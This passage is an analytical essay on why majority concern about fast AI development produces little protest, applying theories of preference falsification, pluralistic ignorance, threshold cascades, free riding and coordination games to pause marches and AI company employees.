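# Turning majority opinion on AI risk into collective action: preference falsification and common knowledge

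## The gap between opinion and action on AI

Social scientists use preference falsification and common knowledge to explain how most of a population can hold a view with little visible effect. Preference falsification occurs when people misstate what they want because they expect to suffer for being honest. Common knowledge concerns what people know about each other's views, and about each other's knowledge of those views. Scholars have applied these ideas to unexpected revolutions, racial segregation and climate change, and artificial intelligence is a recent and unsettled case.

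In a late September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). That share amounts to well over a hundred million people. On 11 July, about 400 people had marched in San Francisco past the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable AI systems (Financial Express, 2026, *'Stop AI Race'*). The organisers' only demand was that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to a pause, provided every other major lab credibly did the same. Why did so few of the people who think AI is developing too quickly join the march?

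The two figures differ partly because they measure different wishes. A person who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a pause, meaning a temporary halt to building more capable AI systems, but may also want to slow development, regulate it or ban it permanently, or may want none of these. The march also took place in one city on one Saturday. Even allowing for this, the crowd was a tiny fraction of the people in and around San Francisco who would probably tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast.

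### What counts as conversion

Conversion is the step from holding an opinion to doing something that might influence a decision. Joining a protest qualifies, as does voting for a candidate because of the candidate's position on AI. Answering a pollster does not, since it takes almost no effort and commits the respondent to nothing. The acts that qualify differ in how much effort and risk they involve and in who finds out about them. These differences help distinguish between explanations for why people do not act. For example, someone who is afraid of an employer can still vote, because the ballot is secret.

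| Act | Who learns of it | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Nobody learns the choice | An hour or so |
| Calling a legislator | The legislator's office | A few minutes |
| Signing a petition | The organisers, often anyone who looks | A minute, and one's name |
| Marching | Bystanders and cameras, perhaps an employer | Half a day and the journey |
| Striking | Employer and colleagues | Pay, possibly the job |
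| Resigning | The employer, and the press if the person speaks | The job, sometimes company shares |

Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* cites a San Francisco Chronicle interview about the July march with Aleesa Carbo, a student and AI researcher. She said that demonstrations alone might not be enough but could prompt people to contact their representatives.

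A lack of protest does not by itself mean that democracy has failed. Most things that majorities want never produce a march, and people elect representatives partly so that they don't have to march for everything. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, had become prominent in major races before the 2026 midterm elections. Counting only marchers would also miss government decisions such as the order Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed in July to pause data centre construction for a year, according to a WIRED post that appears in Drudge Retort's *How Public Opinion Is Turning Against AI* (2026). Her order does not stop the development of more capable models, and the post does not establish that public opinion influenced her.

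Views on AI are also hard to express by voting. According to Labow, 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and a voter who sees no difference between two candidates on AI cannot express a view on it by choosing between them.

### The basic terms

Suppose the lift in a block of forty flats has been broken for a month, and nearly every tenant wants the landlord to replace it. If the tenants go to the landlord together or withhold their rent together, they are engaging in collective action, which means acting jointly for a shared aim. All the tenants could use a new lift, including those who didn't take part.

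Preference falsification is stating a public preference that differs from one's private preference because of an expected social or material penalty. A private preference is what a person wants when nobody else will learn of it, and a public preference is what they say or show to others that they want. For example, a tenant who wants a new lift may tell her landlord that the stairs are good exercise because her lease is up for renewal. A neighbour who merely skips the tenants' meeting, perhaps because he is tired, has not falsified his preference. The economist Timur Kuran drew the distinction between private and public preferences in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), a theory of why revolutions come as a surprise, and equated the private preference with the position a person would take in a secret ballot.

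A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe or want, such as a tenant's guess at how many neighbours would like a new lift. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group hold a view while wrongly believing that most others do not. Miller's *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, gives the example of confused students who stay silent when their lecturer invites questions. Each student takes the others' silence as a sign that they have understood, and concludes that he alone is confused. Around 1930 the psychologist Daniel Katz surveyed American college students and found that most White fraternity members had no personal objection to admitting members of racial minorities, but believed they were in the minority and consistently voted to keep them out.

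A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it, and common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class of students who each arrive knowing that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, though each student may think she is the only one who knows. It becomes common knowledge when a student says it aloud to the class.

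The best-known example of how common knowledge forms is Hans Christian Andersen's tale in which a child says aloud that the emperor is naked. As the psychologist Steven Pinker points out in *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge*, the onlookers could already see this. The child's remark lets them know that everyone else has seen it too, and their deference turns to ridicule. One conspicuous event is enough to create this shared knowledge, without anyone having to work through the endless chain of "I know that you know".

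Common knowledge helps in coordination games, where each person benefits from acting only if enough others act too. If forty tenants withhold their rent together, their landlord may install a lift, but a tenant who does so alone may get an eviction notice. Even if all forty are angry, each has to expect the others to withhold their rent, and the others will do so only if they expect the same of her.

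### Hiding a view and misjudging others

A person may hide a view out of fear, or may speak freely but misjudge how many others agree. Discussions of silent majorities often conflate these two conditions, although either can occur without the other. Pinker describes dictatorships in which both occur, because citizens hide their opinions to escape punishment and so nobody can tell how many are discontented.

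People can hide an opinion without misjudging how many others share it, and the reverse is also possible. In an office where all the staff complain about the director over lunch but praise him in meetings, they hide their view from him but know how many colleagues share it. By contrast, a woman might tell anyone who will listen that AI is moving too fast, yet suppose that only a quarter of the country agrees with her. She isn't hiding her opinion, but if the polls are right, she badly underestimates how many people share it.

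Her mistake can be explained without fear, because people judge a large group by the members they can see. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* reports that the most visible members are often untypical. Among prison guards and prisoners, hardliners tended to present themselves as spokesmen for their side, so each group looked harsher than it was. People across the world underestimate how many others worry about climate change, and the review partly blames media attention to climate change deniers. People may misjudge opinion on AI in a similar way if enthusiasts and company heads do most of the talking, but that would need separate evidence.

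Each condition can produce the other. In *Now out of Never*, on Eastern Europe in 1989, Kuran argued that people who suppressed their dislike of their governments "misled everyone, including themselves" about the chances of a successful uprising. Conversely, a fraternity member who thinks he is outnumbered has a reason to keep quiet. The silent classroom involves some of both, because the student misreads the others and also fears asking a stupid question. But the remedies differ. Accurate figures would correct the woman's mistake but would not help the office staff, who need protection from the director or a way to speak anonymously.

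### Five explanations and what each predicts

In the block of flats, two tenants out of forty turn up to the meeting about the lift. The others may not care much, may be leaving it to those two, may fear the landlord, may assume their neighbours don't mind the stairs, may think the landlord will never pay, or may not have heard about the meeting. Each explanation has a counterpart in the case of AI, and any of them could produce a small turnout, so we can't tell from the size of a march which ones are true. Different explanations may also apply to different people. Calling one the main cause means that removing it would change turnout the most.

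One possible explanation for the gap is that people say AI is moving too fast when a pollster asks, but otherwise seldom think about it. The issue would then have low salience, meaning that it matters little to them compared with other issues, whichever side they take. If this is the main cause, AI should rank low when people name the country's most important problems in their own words, and few should say that it would change their vote. Answers should also shift a good deal when the question mentions a drawback of slowing down, such as losing ground to China. A related explanation is that the demands are too weak. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests built on hedged demands, such as a promise by companies to pause if everyone else does, "can only rally so many people". If so, a plainer demand should draw a larger crowd from the same city.

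Free riding means leaving others to do the work of securing a shared benefit because one will receive it anyway. If a pause in AI development made people safer, it would protect those who stayed at home as much as those who marched, and one extra marcher would hardly affect whether it happened. Kuran also assumes that one person's influence on the outcome is negligible, and so leaves it out of that person's calculation. If free riding keeps people at home, we would expect them to care about AI, say so openly and know that others agree. We would also expect easy acts such as signing petitions to be common and demanding ones to be rare. People who hear that a large crowd is coming should become less inclined to go, because the crowd can manage without them.

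Every mass movement faces free riding, yet some still draw large crowds. A march in London in February 2026 was the biggest AI protest the country had seen, but its numbers were still "tiny" beside those for some other causes, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Free riding can explain that difference only if something makes it worse for AI, perhaps that fewer people have friends who are going and would notice their absence.

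Preference falsification predicts that what people say will depend on who is listening. Support for a pause should be higher in anonymous surveys than in statements people make under their own names, and the gap should be wider among people with more to lose by speaking openly, such as AI company employees, than among retired people. Employees should speak differently after they leave, and opposition should appear in votes before it appears in street protests. The explanation is harder to apply to the general public, because the 64% who said AI is developing too quickly were willing to tell a stranger, online or by telephone. Fear might still stop them from saying so to a manager or asking for something stronger.

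People may also fail to act because they lack common knowledge of their agreement. They may be wrong about each other, in which case their average guess at the share who agree should fall well below the real share. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* defines pluralistic ignorance by this comparison, which is compatible with people's tendency to assume that others think as they do: worried people may guess higher than unworried people while both guess too low. Or people may guess correctly but not know that others have too, so nobody expects anyone else to turn up. A newspaper poll can correct a wrong guess without solving this second problem, because a reader who learns that 64% agree with her does not learn that her neighbours read the same page.

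In either version of the explanation, people should be more willing to join when they learn that many others agree or intend to march. Free riding predicts the reverse, so experiments on this point are unusually informative. If people lack common knowledge in the strict sense, an announcement they all hear together should also have more effect than the same facts sent to each of them privately, and protest should grow in jumps after conspicuous events. It would count against the explanation if people already guessed the poll results correctly and public announcements didn't change their behaviour.

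Someone who is worried about AI, says so openly and knows that most people agree may still see no way to succeed. ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) reproduces a post by Garrison Lovely about a small protest in New York in May 2024. He noticed that the passers-by who engaged were supportive, and that their most common objection was that AI doom was inevitable. This is one man's impression of the people who happened to stop. If such fatalism is widespread, surveys should find many worried people who say that the companies, or China, will press on whatever anyone does, and turnout should rise when there is a winnable target, such as a planning decision on a local data centre. Fatalism is easy to confuse with a lack of common knowledge, because marching is indeed futile if nobody else comes. A survey could separate the two by asking whether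 a million marchers would change anything, since people who are waiting for others to join would say yes and fatalists would say no.

Lack of organisation belongs with futility, since in both cases a willing person has no usable way to act. Wikisum's *Brady, Verba, and Schlozman*, a set of student notes, summarises a well-known article on participation as saying that people stay out of politics because they can't take part, don't want to, or were never asked. Klandermans and Oegema, who studied the Dutch peace movement, likewise listed four reasons for missing a mass demonstration: no sympathy for the movement, no attempt by anyone to mobilise the person, no motivation, and practical barriers. If a lack of organisation is holding back AI protest, most sympathisers should report that nobody invited them to anything, and turnout should follow the number of organisers and invitations more closely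 than it follows the polls.

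## Models of how a majority can stay hidden

Most people in a crowd may want to act but do nothing because each is waiting for others to go first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). His models cover choices with two options, such as joining a riot or staying out of it, where the benefits or drawbacks for each person depend on how many others join. For example, joining a riot gets safer as it grows because police are less likely to catch any one rioter. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before that person will. At that point, the person begins to see the benefits of joining as greater than the drawbacks.

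### Granovetter's crowd of 100

A hundred people are milling around in a square. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

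If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, one person still breaks a window, but everyone else needs to see at least two rioters, so the riot ends. Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

For any crowd, let F(x) be the share of people whose thresholds are at or below x, and let r(t) be the share rioting at time t. The share rioting at the next step is r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the altered crowd, this happens at r = 1%.

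Because that result might depend on the even spacing of the thresholds, Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When people's thresholds lie close to that average, no more than about six people riot. Once the standard deviation, a measure of spread, passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100. Since the average stays the same throughout, people's average willingness to act is a poor guide to how many will act.

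Chance also affects how many people join a riot. Suppose that 1% of a city's residents have each threshold from 0 to 99, and that every crowd is a random hundred of them. By Granovetter's calculation, 37% of crowds will contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14% will contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. About half of all crowds will therefore produce at most one rioter, even though the thresholds in the city stay the same. For the same reason, one poorly attended march is weak evidence about the next. A long run of them is harder to attribute to chance, since the probability of ten such crowds in a row each producing at most one rioter is about one in a thousand.

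Friendships also affect who joins a riot. Someone with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 out of 100 people rioting stays out if they are all strangers. But if she knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and she counts each friend twice, the rioters weigh 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and she joins. In Granovetter's simulations, adding friendships to the crowd with evenly spaced thresholds usually cut the riot from 100 people to one, because they disturbed the exact sequence on which it depended. A population is therefore still quite unlikely to act even when everyone in it would follow someone else.

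A person's threshold for joining in is also different from their desire to take part. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not particularly want to steal cars. They joined in because they would have lost status by holding back once others had started. Their thresholds were low, and anyone who saw only their behaviour would have concluded that they were keen to steal.

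### Where thresholds come from

Granovetter takes thresholds as given, whereas Kuran tries to explain them. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he divides what a person gets from taking a public position into three parts. The first is the outcome, such as a better government. The second is reputation, meaning the rewards and punishments she receives from other people for the position. The third is the value of speaking truthfully, which she gives up by professing something she does not believe. Her own voice hardly affects the outcome, so her choice depends on reputation and truthfulness. Kuran's 1989 paper therefore includes only those two.

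Let S be the share of people she expects to side openly with the opposition, and let x, between 0 and 1, measure how far she privately prefers it. She then compares two sums:

- Siding with the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- Siding with the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

The functions f and F are the reputational rewards in each camp, which rise with the camp's size. N is the satisfaction of honesty, which rises as her public position gets closer to her private one. Her threshold is the value of S at which the two sums are equal.

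In an invented example, reputation is worth ten points multiplied by the share of people in one's camp, and complete honesty is worth four points. A citizen's threshold for open opposition is then 0.7 − 0.4x, where x runs from 0 for the government's firmest private supporter to 1 for its firmest private opponent. The opponent waits until 30% of people are in open opposition, and the supporter waits until 70% are. If everyone expects no open opposition, there will be none, even if every citizen privately wants the government gone.

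If these people placed no value on honesty, they would all have a threshold of 50% and would change sides together. Kuran uses this point against an earlier theory by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which people respond only to personal rewards and punishments. The Shah of Iran's supporters did not all desert him at once in 1978 and 1979, and some stood by him at great risk even after he had fallen.

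*Now out of Never* contains Kuran's best-known illustration, a society of ten people. At first only one person, or 10% of the society, openly opposes the government. The next two people will join only if 20% already oppose it openly, so the opposition doesn't grow. Then something, perhaps a bad experience with an official, lowers the second person's threshold from 20% to 10%. The table shows what each person does before and after that change.

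| Person | Threshold before | Joins? | Threshold after | Open opposition when they decide | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | Yes | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| 2 | 20% | No | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| 3 | 20% | No | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| 4 | 30% | No | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| 5 | 40% | No | 40% | 40% | Yes |
| 6 | 50% | No | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| 7 | 60% | No | 60% | 60% | Yes |
| 8 | 70% | No | 70% | 70% | Yes |
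| 9 | 80% | No | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| 10 | 100% | No | 100% | 90% | No |

A slight change in one person raises open opposition from 10% to 90%. If the third person's threshold had been 30%, the same change would have raised opposition only to 20%.

Some of the 90% may have wanted a new government all along, but the ninth person might privately prefer the old one and have joined only because holding out had become dangerous. Kuran thinks this is why revolutionary governments so often turn on people who took part in the revolution. These governments suspect, with reason, that many of their supporters would desert if it were safe. So a crowd can be larger or smaller than private support for its cause would suggest.

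### Why participants are surprised

Kuran found that revolutions often surprised even their own leaders. At the start of 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that people his age would die before revolution came to Russia. In December 1978, weeks before the Shah fled, Ayatollah Khomeini's lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

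According to Kuran, people know what they themselves want, and perhaps what their families and close friends want, but nobody knows how many strangers agree or what it would take for those strangers to openly join them. A citizen could in principle poll the others, but Kuran thinks this is unlikely because polling takes time and money and most of the benefit would go to other people.

Discontent can also grow greatly without visible effect. In the 1989 model, a rise in private hostility to the government can create the conditions for a revolution but cannot start one by itself. A revolution also requires a change in what people expect others to do, or in the rewards and penalties for supporting each side. In the invented example, cutting the government's reputational reward from ten points to six lowers the threshold of its firmest opponent from 30% to 12.5%. This fits Kuran's observation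 that the French and Iranian revolutions both followed a relaxation of repression, which one might have expected to calm people. In East Germany in 1989, protest also grew far faster than anyone had foreseen.

If the model applied to AI, support for a pause could rise in polls for years while marches stayed small, though low salience would produce the same pattern.

### Misjudging others without hiding anything

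Kuran's citizens misjudge one another because they conceal what they think. According to Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, a population can misjudge itself even when everyone speaks honestly. Their model, which the journal PNAS published in February, follows simulated people who can support an old norm, support a new one or keep quiet. Each person has a private attitude and a guess at the average attitude of everyone else, and chooses the action with the highest value of

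u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂ỹx

Here x is 1 for supporting the new norm, −1 for supporting the old one and 0 for silence. The benefit of the new norm is b, and c is what a person loses by taking either side in public. Her own attitude is y and her guess about others' attitude is ỹ, both on a scale from −1 (for the old norm) to 1 (for the new). The weight k₁ is how much she cares about acting on her own view, and k₂ is how much she cares about fitting in.

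The weights depend on the culture. A tight culture has strict norms and punishes people who break them, so k₂ is high and k₁ is low. A loose culture tolerates deviation, so k₁ is high and k₂ is low. For example, a woman might mildly favour the new norm (y = 0.4) but believe that others oppose it (ỹ = −0.6). With b and c both at 0.2, as in the paper's main simulations, and both weights at 0.5, supporting the new norm scores −0.1 and supporting the old one scores −0.3. Silence scores 0, so she keeps quiet. If k₁ is 0.2 and k₂ is 0.9, her opinions are unchanged, but the new norm scores −0.46 and the old one scores 0.06, so she publicly supports a norm she privately rejects.

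After each round people revise their attitudes and their guesses about what others think. When a new norm brings some benefit, private attitudes start to shift towards it. At first too few people change their behaviour to alter the average that everyone observes, so the rest have little reason to revise their guesses. This creates a gap between what people think and what others believe they think, even if nobody lies or stays silent. The gap closes as more people visibly switch.

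The main result is that the gap opens quickly in loose cultures, reaches a high peak and then shrinks, while in tight ones it is smaller but lasts longer. Preference falsification falls steadily in both, so people can badly misjudge what others think even when there is very little of it. If this applies to AI, Americans who freely tell pollsters that development is too fast might still underestimate how many others agree, especially if opinion has moved quickly. For loose cultures, Gavrilets and colleagues recommend stressing the benefits of the new norm and publicising accurate polls. For tight ones, they recommend making it safer to speak, through anonymity or legal protection.

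The paper's model is not based on data, and some of the lag comes from its assumption that in loose cultures the benefit of a new norm affects people's attitudes more strongly than their guesses about others. The model also leaves out distorted media coverage and unrepresentative circles of friends, either of which could matter a good deal for AI. It doesn't predict how long a gap would last. Gavrilets and colleagues estimate that 500 steps of the simulation might correspond to 50 to 100 days for a daily habit such as recycling, but to between 10 and 40 years for attitudes to abortion. The model does show that honest people can misjudge each other in this way, but surveys are needed to find out whether they do so about AI.

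### What people risk by calling for a pause

Kuran's main cases come from countries where people could be imprisoned or killed for dissent. *COU 4*, a university teaching page on mass uprisings, explains that protesting with a handful of others can get a person killed, while protesting with thousands carries little risk. Because the risk falls so steeply as the crowd grows, people have high thresholds for joining. Does someone who wants AI development to pause face anything comparable?

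An ordinary American mostly doesn't face a serious penalty for speaking up about AI risk. She may face some teasing, or an awkward conversation if her manager is enthusiastic about AI, but nobody will arrest her. If the reputational stakes in the invented example fall from ten points to one, anyone whose private preference is above about 0.63 speaks up even if nobody else does. Public and private opinion should then roughly agree, and people's frankness in polls about AI suggests that they do. Newspapers also publish such polls, so citizens don't have to conduct their own, as they would in Kuran's account of why discontent stays secret.

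Kuran, however, argued that his theory of preference falsification also applies to democracies, because social disapproval can silence people without the police. *Private Truths, Public Lies* applies it to affirmative action in the United States and caste in India. Gavrilets and colleagues cite a study of Republicans who support childhood vaccination. These Republicans are a majority in their party, but they took less part in online discussions dominated by an anti-vaccine minority because they expected conflict.

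The comparison with AI is only partly convincing. Those Republicans feared a hostile group on their own side, and most people who worry about AI have no obvious equivalent to fear. It seems more likely that people soften their views, not saying that they want to halt AI or fear human extinction because they could sound like cranks. Polls on milder statements would miss that kind of falsification.

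Citizens can also have thresholds without hiding anything. Granovetter's examples include people at a boring lecture who won't leave until enough others have left. Someone who tells everyone what she thinks may still feel foolish at a march of forty people and proud at a march of forty thousand. Granovetter's model may therefore be useful for the public even where Kuran's is not. It would fail if most people's thresholds were 0 or 100%, because they would march or stay at home whatever others did. Many people who care little about AI presumably have a threshold of 100%.

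An employee of an AI company has much more to lose, including her salary, any unvested shares and the goodwill of people she may want to work with again. The risk also falls as others join her, because her employer can easily dismiss the only person who signs a letter calling for a pause but can hardly dismiss half the research staff. Granovetter makes the same point about strikes, and expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than tenured teachers.

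Still, unlike an Iranian under the Shah, she can resign and find other work. Resignations may make a cascade less likely, because the people most willing to speak out are probably also among the most willing to leave. A company that loses them is like the crowd of 100 after the person with threshold 1 has gone. A senior researcher may also believe that she could affect whether a pause happens, and so consider the outcome when deciding whether to speak. That might lead her to speak sooner. It might equally lead her to stay quiet and keep her influence, which would not be preference falsification unless she also feared a penalty. The public statements that AI researchers made in September 2026 bear on how often any of this happens.

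Politicians risk losing donors and the support of party leaders, and opponents may accuse them of helping China take the lead. They too are safer in numbers, since fifty legislators are harder to single out than one. But they gain votes by agreeing with the majority, and they can pay for private polls to learn what it thinks. A politician who says nothing about a pause may be hiding a strong opinion or may not have one.

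Of the three, the employee most resembles the people Kuran had in mind. Such employees are few, but Kuran weights each person by influence, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. A cascade among a few thousand AI researchers could therefore matter a great deal even if the public never joined it.

### Can anyone observe a threshold in advance?

One objection to all these models is that they can explain any outcome. If a protest spreads, someone can say the thresholds were close together, and if it dies out, that there was a gap, without having measured the thresholds beforehand. Granovetter himself calls it a "tautological procedure" to infer people's thresholds from the order in which they acted.

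*What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) observes that cascade models had become the main way of understanding the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010, but a widely shared explanation can still be circular. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) reports computer simulations designed to test Kuran's explanation of why revolutionary cascades are possible but rare. Such simulations can show which thresholds would produce a cascade, but not that real people have them.

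A better reply is to estimate thresholds in one place and use them to predict behaviour in another. Granovetter describes David Dozier's attempt to do this with records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's characteristics related to her threshold, then predicted adoption in the other five. His threshold model did worse than standard methods when those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds. Above that level it did far better, and many of its predictions were almost exactly right. Granovetter urges caution because some of the characteristics could only have been measured after the period began and may have resulted from adoption.

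Kuran replies that unpredictability follows from the theory, because people who hide their preferences from each other also hide them from forecasters. He called a later article *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995). This defence is weak on its own, since people fail to foresee many events for reasons unrelated to preference falsification. The theory is easier to test through its predictions for ordinary times, such as a gap between what people say anonymously and what they say under their own names.

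Researchers could similarly ask employees at AI companies, anonymously, how many colleagues would have to sign a call for a pause before they would sign it themselves, and compare the answers with what happens when such a letter circulates. But Granovetter stresses that a person's threshold depends on the situation, so an employee who would need 200 colleagues to sign first this year might need only 20 after a serious accident.

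## Models of coordination, free riding and common knowledge

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not voluntarily act on a shared interest, even if they agree unanimously about the goal and how to reach it. His argument is a reason to doubt threshold models, which assume that each person will join in once enough others have. If he was right, every adult in America could want a pause in AI development and still not protest for one, even if nobody hid their opinion or misjudged anyone else's.

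### One marcher among a million

Olson's argument applies to public goods, which are benefits that nobody can practicably withhold from people who did nothing to obtain them. National defence is the standard example. Olson pointed out that, despite the force of patriotism, no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions. The benefits of an AI pause would also reach everyone, whether or not they helped win it, so a self-interested person deciding whether to help should count only the difference her own effort would make.

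Let B be what a pause is worth to her, c what marching costs her, and q the probability that her presence turns a failure into a success. She marches only if

qB > c

Olson mostly wrote about whether one person's contribution would be noticeable, and he comes closest to this formula in a footnote on utopian movements.

Suppose a pause in AI development is worth $10,000 to one supporter, and attending a march for it costs her $100 in fares and lost time. Each marcher, up to a million, raises the chance of a pause by one in a million. Her expected benefit from marching is one cent, so she stays home. A million marchers would together spend $100 million on something worth $10 billion to them, but each supporter makes the same calculation and nobody marches.

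Olson argues that in a group this large nobody will notice if she stays at home, so her absence won't cause anyone else to stay at home. This answers the objection that she had better go, because nothing will happen if everyone thinks this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the argument as two cases: if others contribute too little, her contribution won't make it enough, and if they contribute enough, she can benefit without contributing.

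Taken literally, Olson's argument predicts that nobody will march, and Elinor Ostrom records that it became known as the "zero contribution thesis". But about 400 people marched in San Francisco. Olson allowed for such exceptions, since he thought his theory was of little use in explaining philanthropic groups or people devoted to lost causes, whom he suggested leaving to psychologists.

In the case of AI, the weaker assumption is self-interest. If a pause is worth $10,000 to each of 340 million Americans, a one-in-a-million chance of getting it is worth $3.4 million to the country. The marcher therefore has reason to go even if she cares about each stranger 1/34,000 as much as she cares about herself.

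Fear for one's own life adds little to the incentive to take part in collective action. Olson allows in a footnote that a minuscule increase in the probability of an enormous benefit could justify taking part, even for a member of a large group. But if a woman would pay $10 million for a pause that she is certain would save her life, a one-in-a-million chance of bringing it about is worth only $10 to her. The expected benefit is much larger only if she also counts other people's lives. Free riding is therefore a better explanation for inaction among mildly worried people than among those who fear for all of humanity.

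Olson also thought that people ignore costs below a certain level. He used this to explain why people vote for a party they would never give money to, and he thought the same applied to signing petitions. So if few people sign a petition for an AI pause, free riding is probably not the reason.

### When acting pays only in company

In *Rational Ritual*, the game theorist Michael Chwe (2001) distinguishes free-rider problems from coordination problems. In a free-rider problem, as he defines it, no one wants to take part, regardless of what others do. In a coordination problem, each person wants to take part if enough others will. Someone has to change people's motives to solve a free-rider problem, for example by punishing shirkers, but people can solve a coordination problem just by becoming confident that enough others will take part.

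Suppose that each person who takes part in a successful march gains something that people at home miss, such as pride in having been there, and that she values this at $400. The trip still costs $100. She comes out $300 ahead if the march succeeds and $100 behind if it fails. With b for the participant's reward and p for the probability of success, she should march if pb > c, or

p > c/b

Here c/b is a quarter, so she goes if she thinks the march has more than a 25% chance.

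This resembles Olson's condition but uses a different probability. In a march of a million people, the chance of success might be 90% while the chance that one marcher decides the matter is one in a million. Most real marchers have some of both reasons, and for them the condition is

qB + pb > c

Olson's case is the one where b is zero. The pure coordination game is the one where q is too small to matter.

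### Four people who each need three

In a coordination game, p depends on what other people will do, which depends on what they expect others to do. Chwe uses a four-person example to show why it isn't enough for everyone to know that enough of them are willing to protest. Each person will protest only if at least three of the four do, including herself, and each can tell only her friends that she is willing.

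In the first arrangement the friendships form a square, so each person has two friends and doesn't know the person opposite. Each person learns that she and her two friends are willing, which makes three. But she can't tell whether the person opposite is willing. If he isn't, each of her friends knows of only two willing people and will stay at home. She can't rely on them, so she stays at home too, and the others do the same because they face the same uncertainty.

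The second arrangement also has four friendships but is shaped like a kite, with three people who all know each other and a fourth who knows only one of them. Each of the three knows that the other two are willing, and knows that they know it about each other, so all three protest while the fourth stays at home.

The failure in the square depends on people being cautious. If each person thinks there is a 64% chance that the person opposite is willing, and everyone marches when both their friends are willing, the march has a 64% chance of success. Anyone whose loss from marching is less than 64% of her reward from a successful march should then go. A poll could supply such a figure, but it would have to measure willingness to march, and presumably far fewer people are willing to march than think AI is developing too quickly.

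*Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) extends the idea to larger groups, in which people join in stages. A network helps by informing people in each stage about the earlier stages and by creating common knowledge within each stage. *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe, 1996) concludes that the classic bandwagon models make collective action look more fragile than it is. For example, the riot in Granovetter's altered crowd stopped at one person. But if the two people with threshold 2 are friends and know each other's thresholds, they can join together, which makes three rioters, and the other 97 follow.

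Chwe uses this to explain why close friends seem to matter more than acquaintances in recruiting activists. News travels faster through acquaintances, because they know different people, but a person's close friends tend to know each other. He cites Doug McAdam's work on Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. Volunteers with a close tie to another potential participant were more likely to take part, while looser ties made no difference. Close friends can also make someone feel guilty for staying at home, so this evidence doesn't settle the matter. The effect of close ties disappeared in a later analysis that also counted whether volunteers belonged to organisations, although Chwe suggests that close ties and membership may both indicate a group whose members know that the others want to take part.

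Many people who worry about AI follow the subject online and may have no friends who share their worry. Researchers at an AI company, by contrast, often work beside colleagues who all know each other. If Chwe is right, the researchers would find it easier to act together even if they were no more worried than the others.

### The electronic mail game

In theory, even a very long exchange of assurances can leave people too far from common knowledge to coordinate. Rubinstein (1989) showed this in *The Electronic Mail Game*, where only one of two players learns which situation they are in.

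Suppose Ann and Ben lead two groups that want to march together if the city grants a permit, which has a 50% chance of happening. Only Ann hears the decision. If the city grants the permit, her computer automatically e-mails Ben's, his replies, hers confirms the reply, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Marching alone is embarrassing enough that each will go only if the other is more than 50% likely to turn up.

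If Ben receives nothing, there is almost certainly no permit, and he stays at home. If Ann has a permit but receives no reply, then either her message got lost (a 1% chance) or Ben received it and his reply got lost (a 0.99% chance). The first is slightly more likely, so Ben is probably staying at home, and Ann stays at home too. If Ben has replied and heard nothing more, he makes the same calculation about Ann. The argument repeats at every step, so they stay at home even after a hundred messages have arrived.

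*Rational Ritual* describes several ways to relax the requirement, such as asking only that each person be 90% confident that the others are 90% confident, and so on. Strzalecki adds that people don't carry such reasoning to its logical conclusion, and that economists often cite this game to make that point. The result also depends on acting alone having serious consequences. If Ann were willing to march on a one-in-four chance, she would go even without a reply, because the chance that Ben had her message would still be almost even. People can probably coordinate something as undemanding as an afternoon's march with much less than common knowledge.

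*Faulty Communication*, which studies variations on the game, finds that coordination can also fail among larger numbers of people who meet publicly but never all together. A movement with separate local chapters is in roughly this position.

### When nobody knows how many it would take

Marchers are also unsure how many people they need to succeed. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin studied this kind of uncertainty in the 1990s to explain why speculators suddenly attack a currency. *Morris-Shin and Global Games* (Angeletos, 2004) sets out a simple version. Each member of a very large population decides simultaneously whether to attack the status quo, which collapses if the share attacking is at least θ. Attacking reduces a person's payoff by c, and attackers receive b if the status quo collapses. Those who don't attack get zero.

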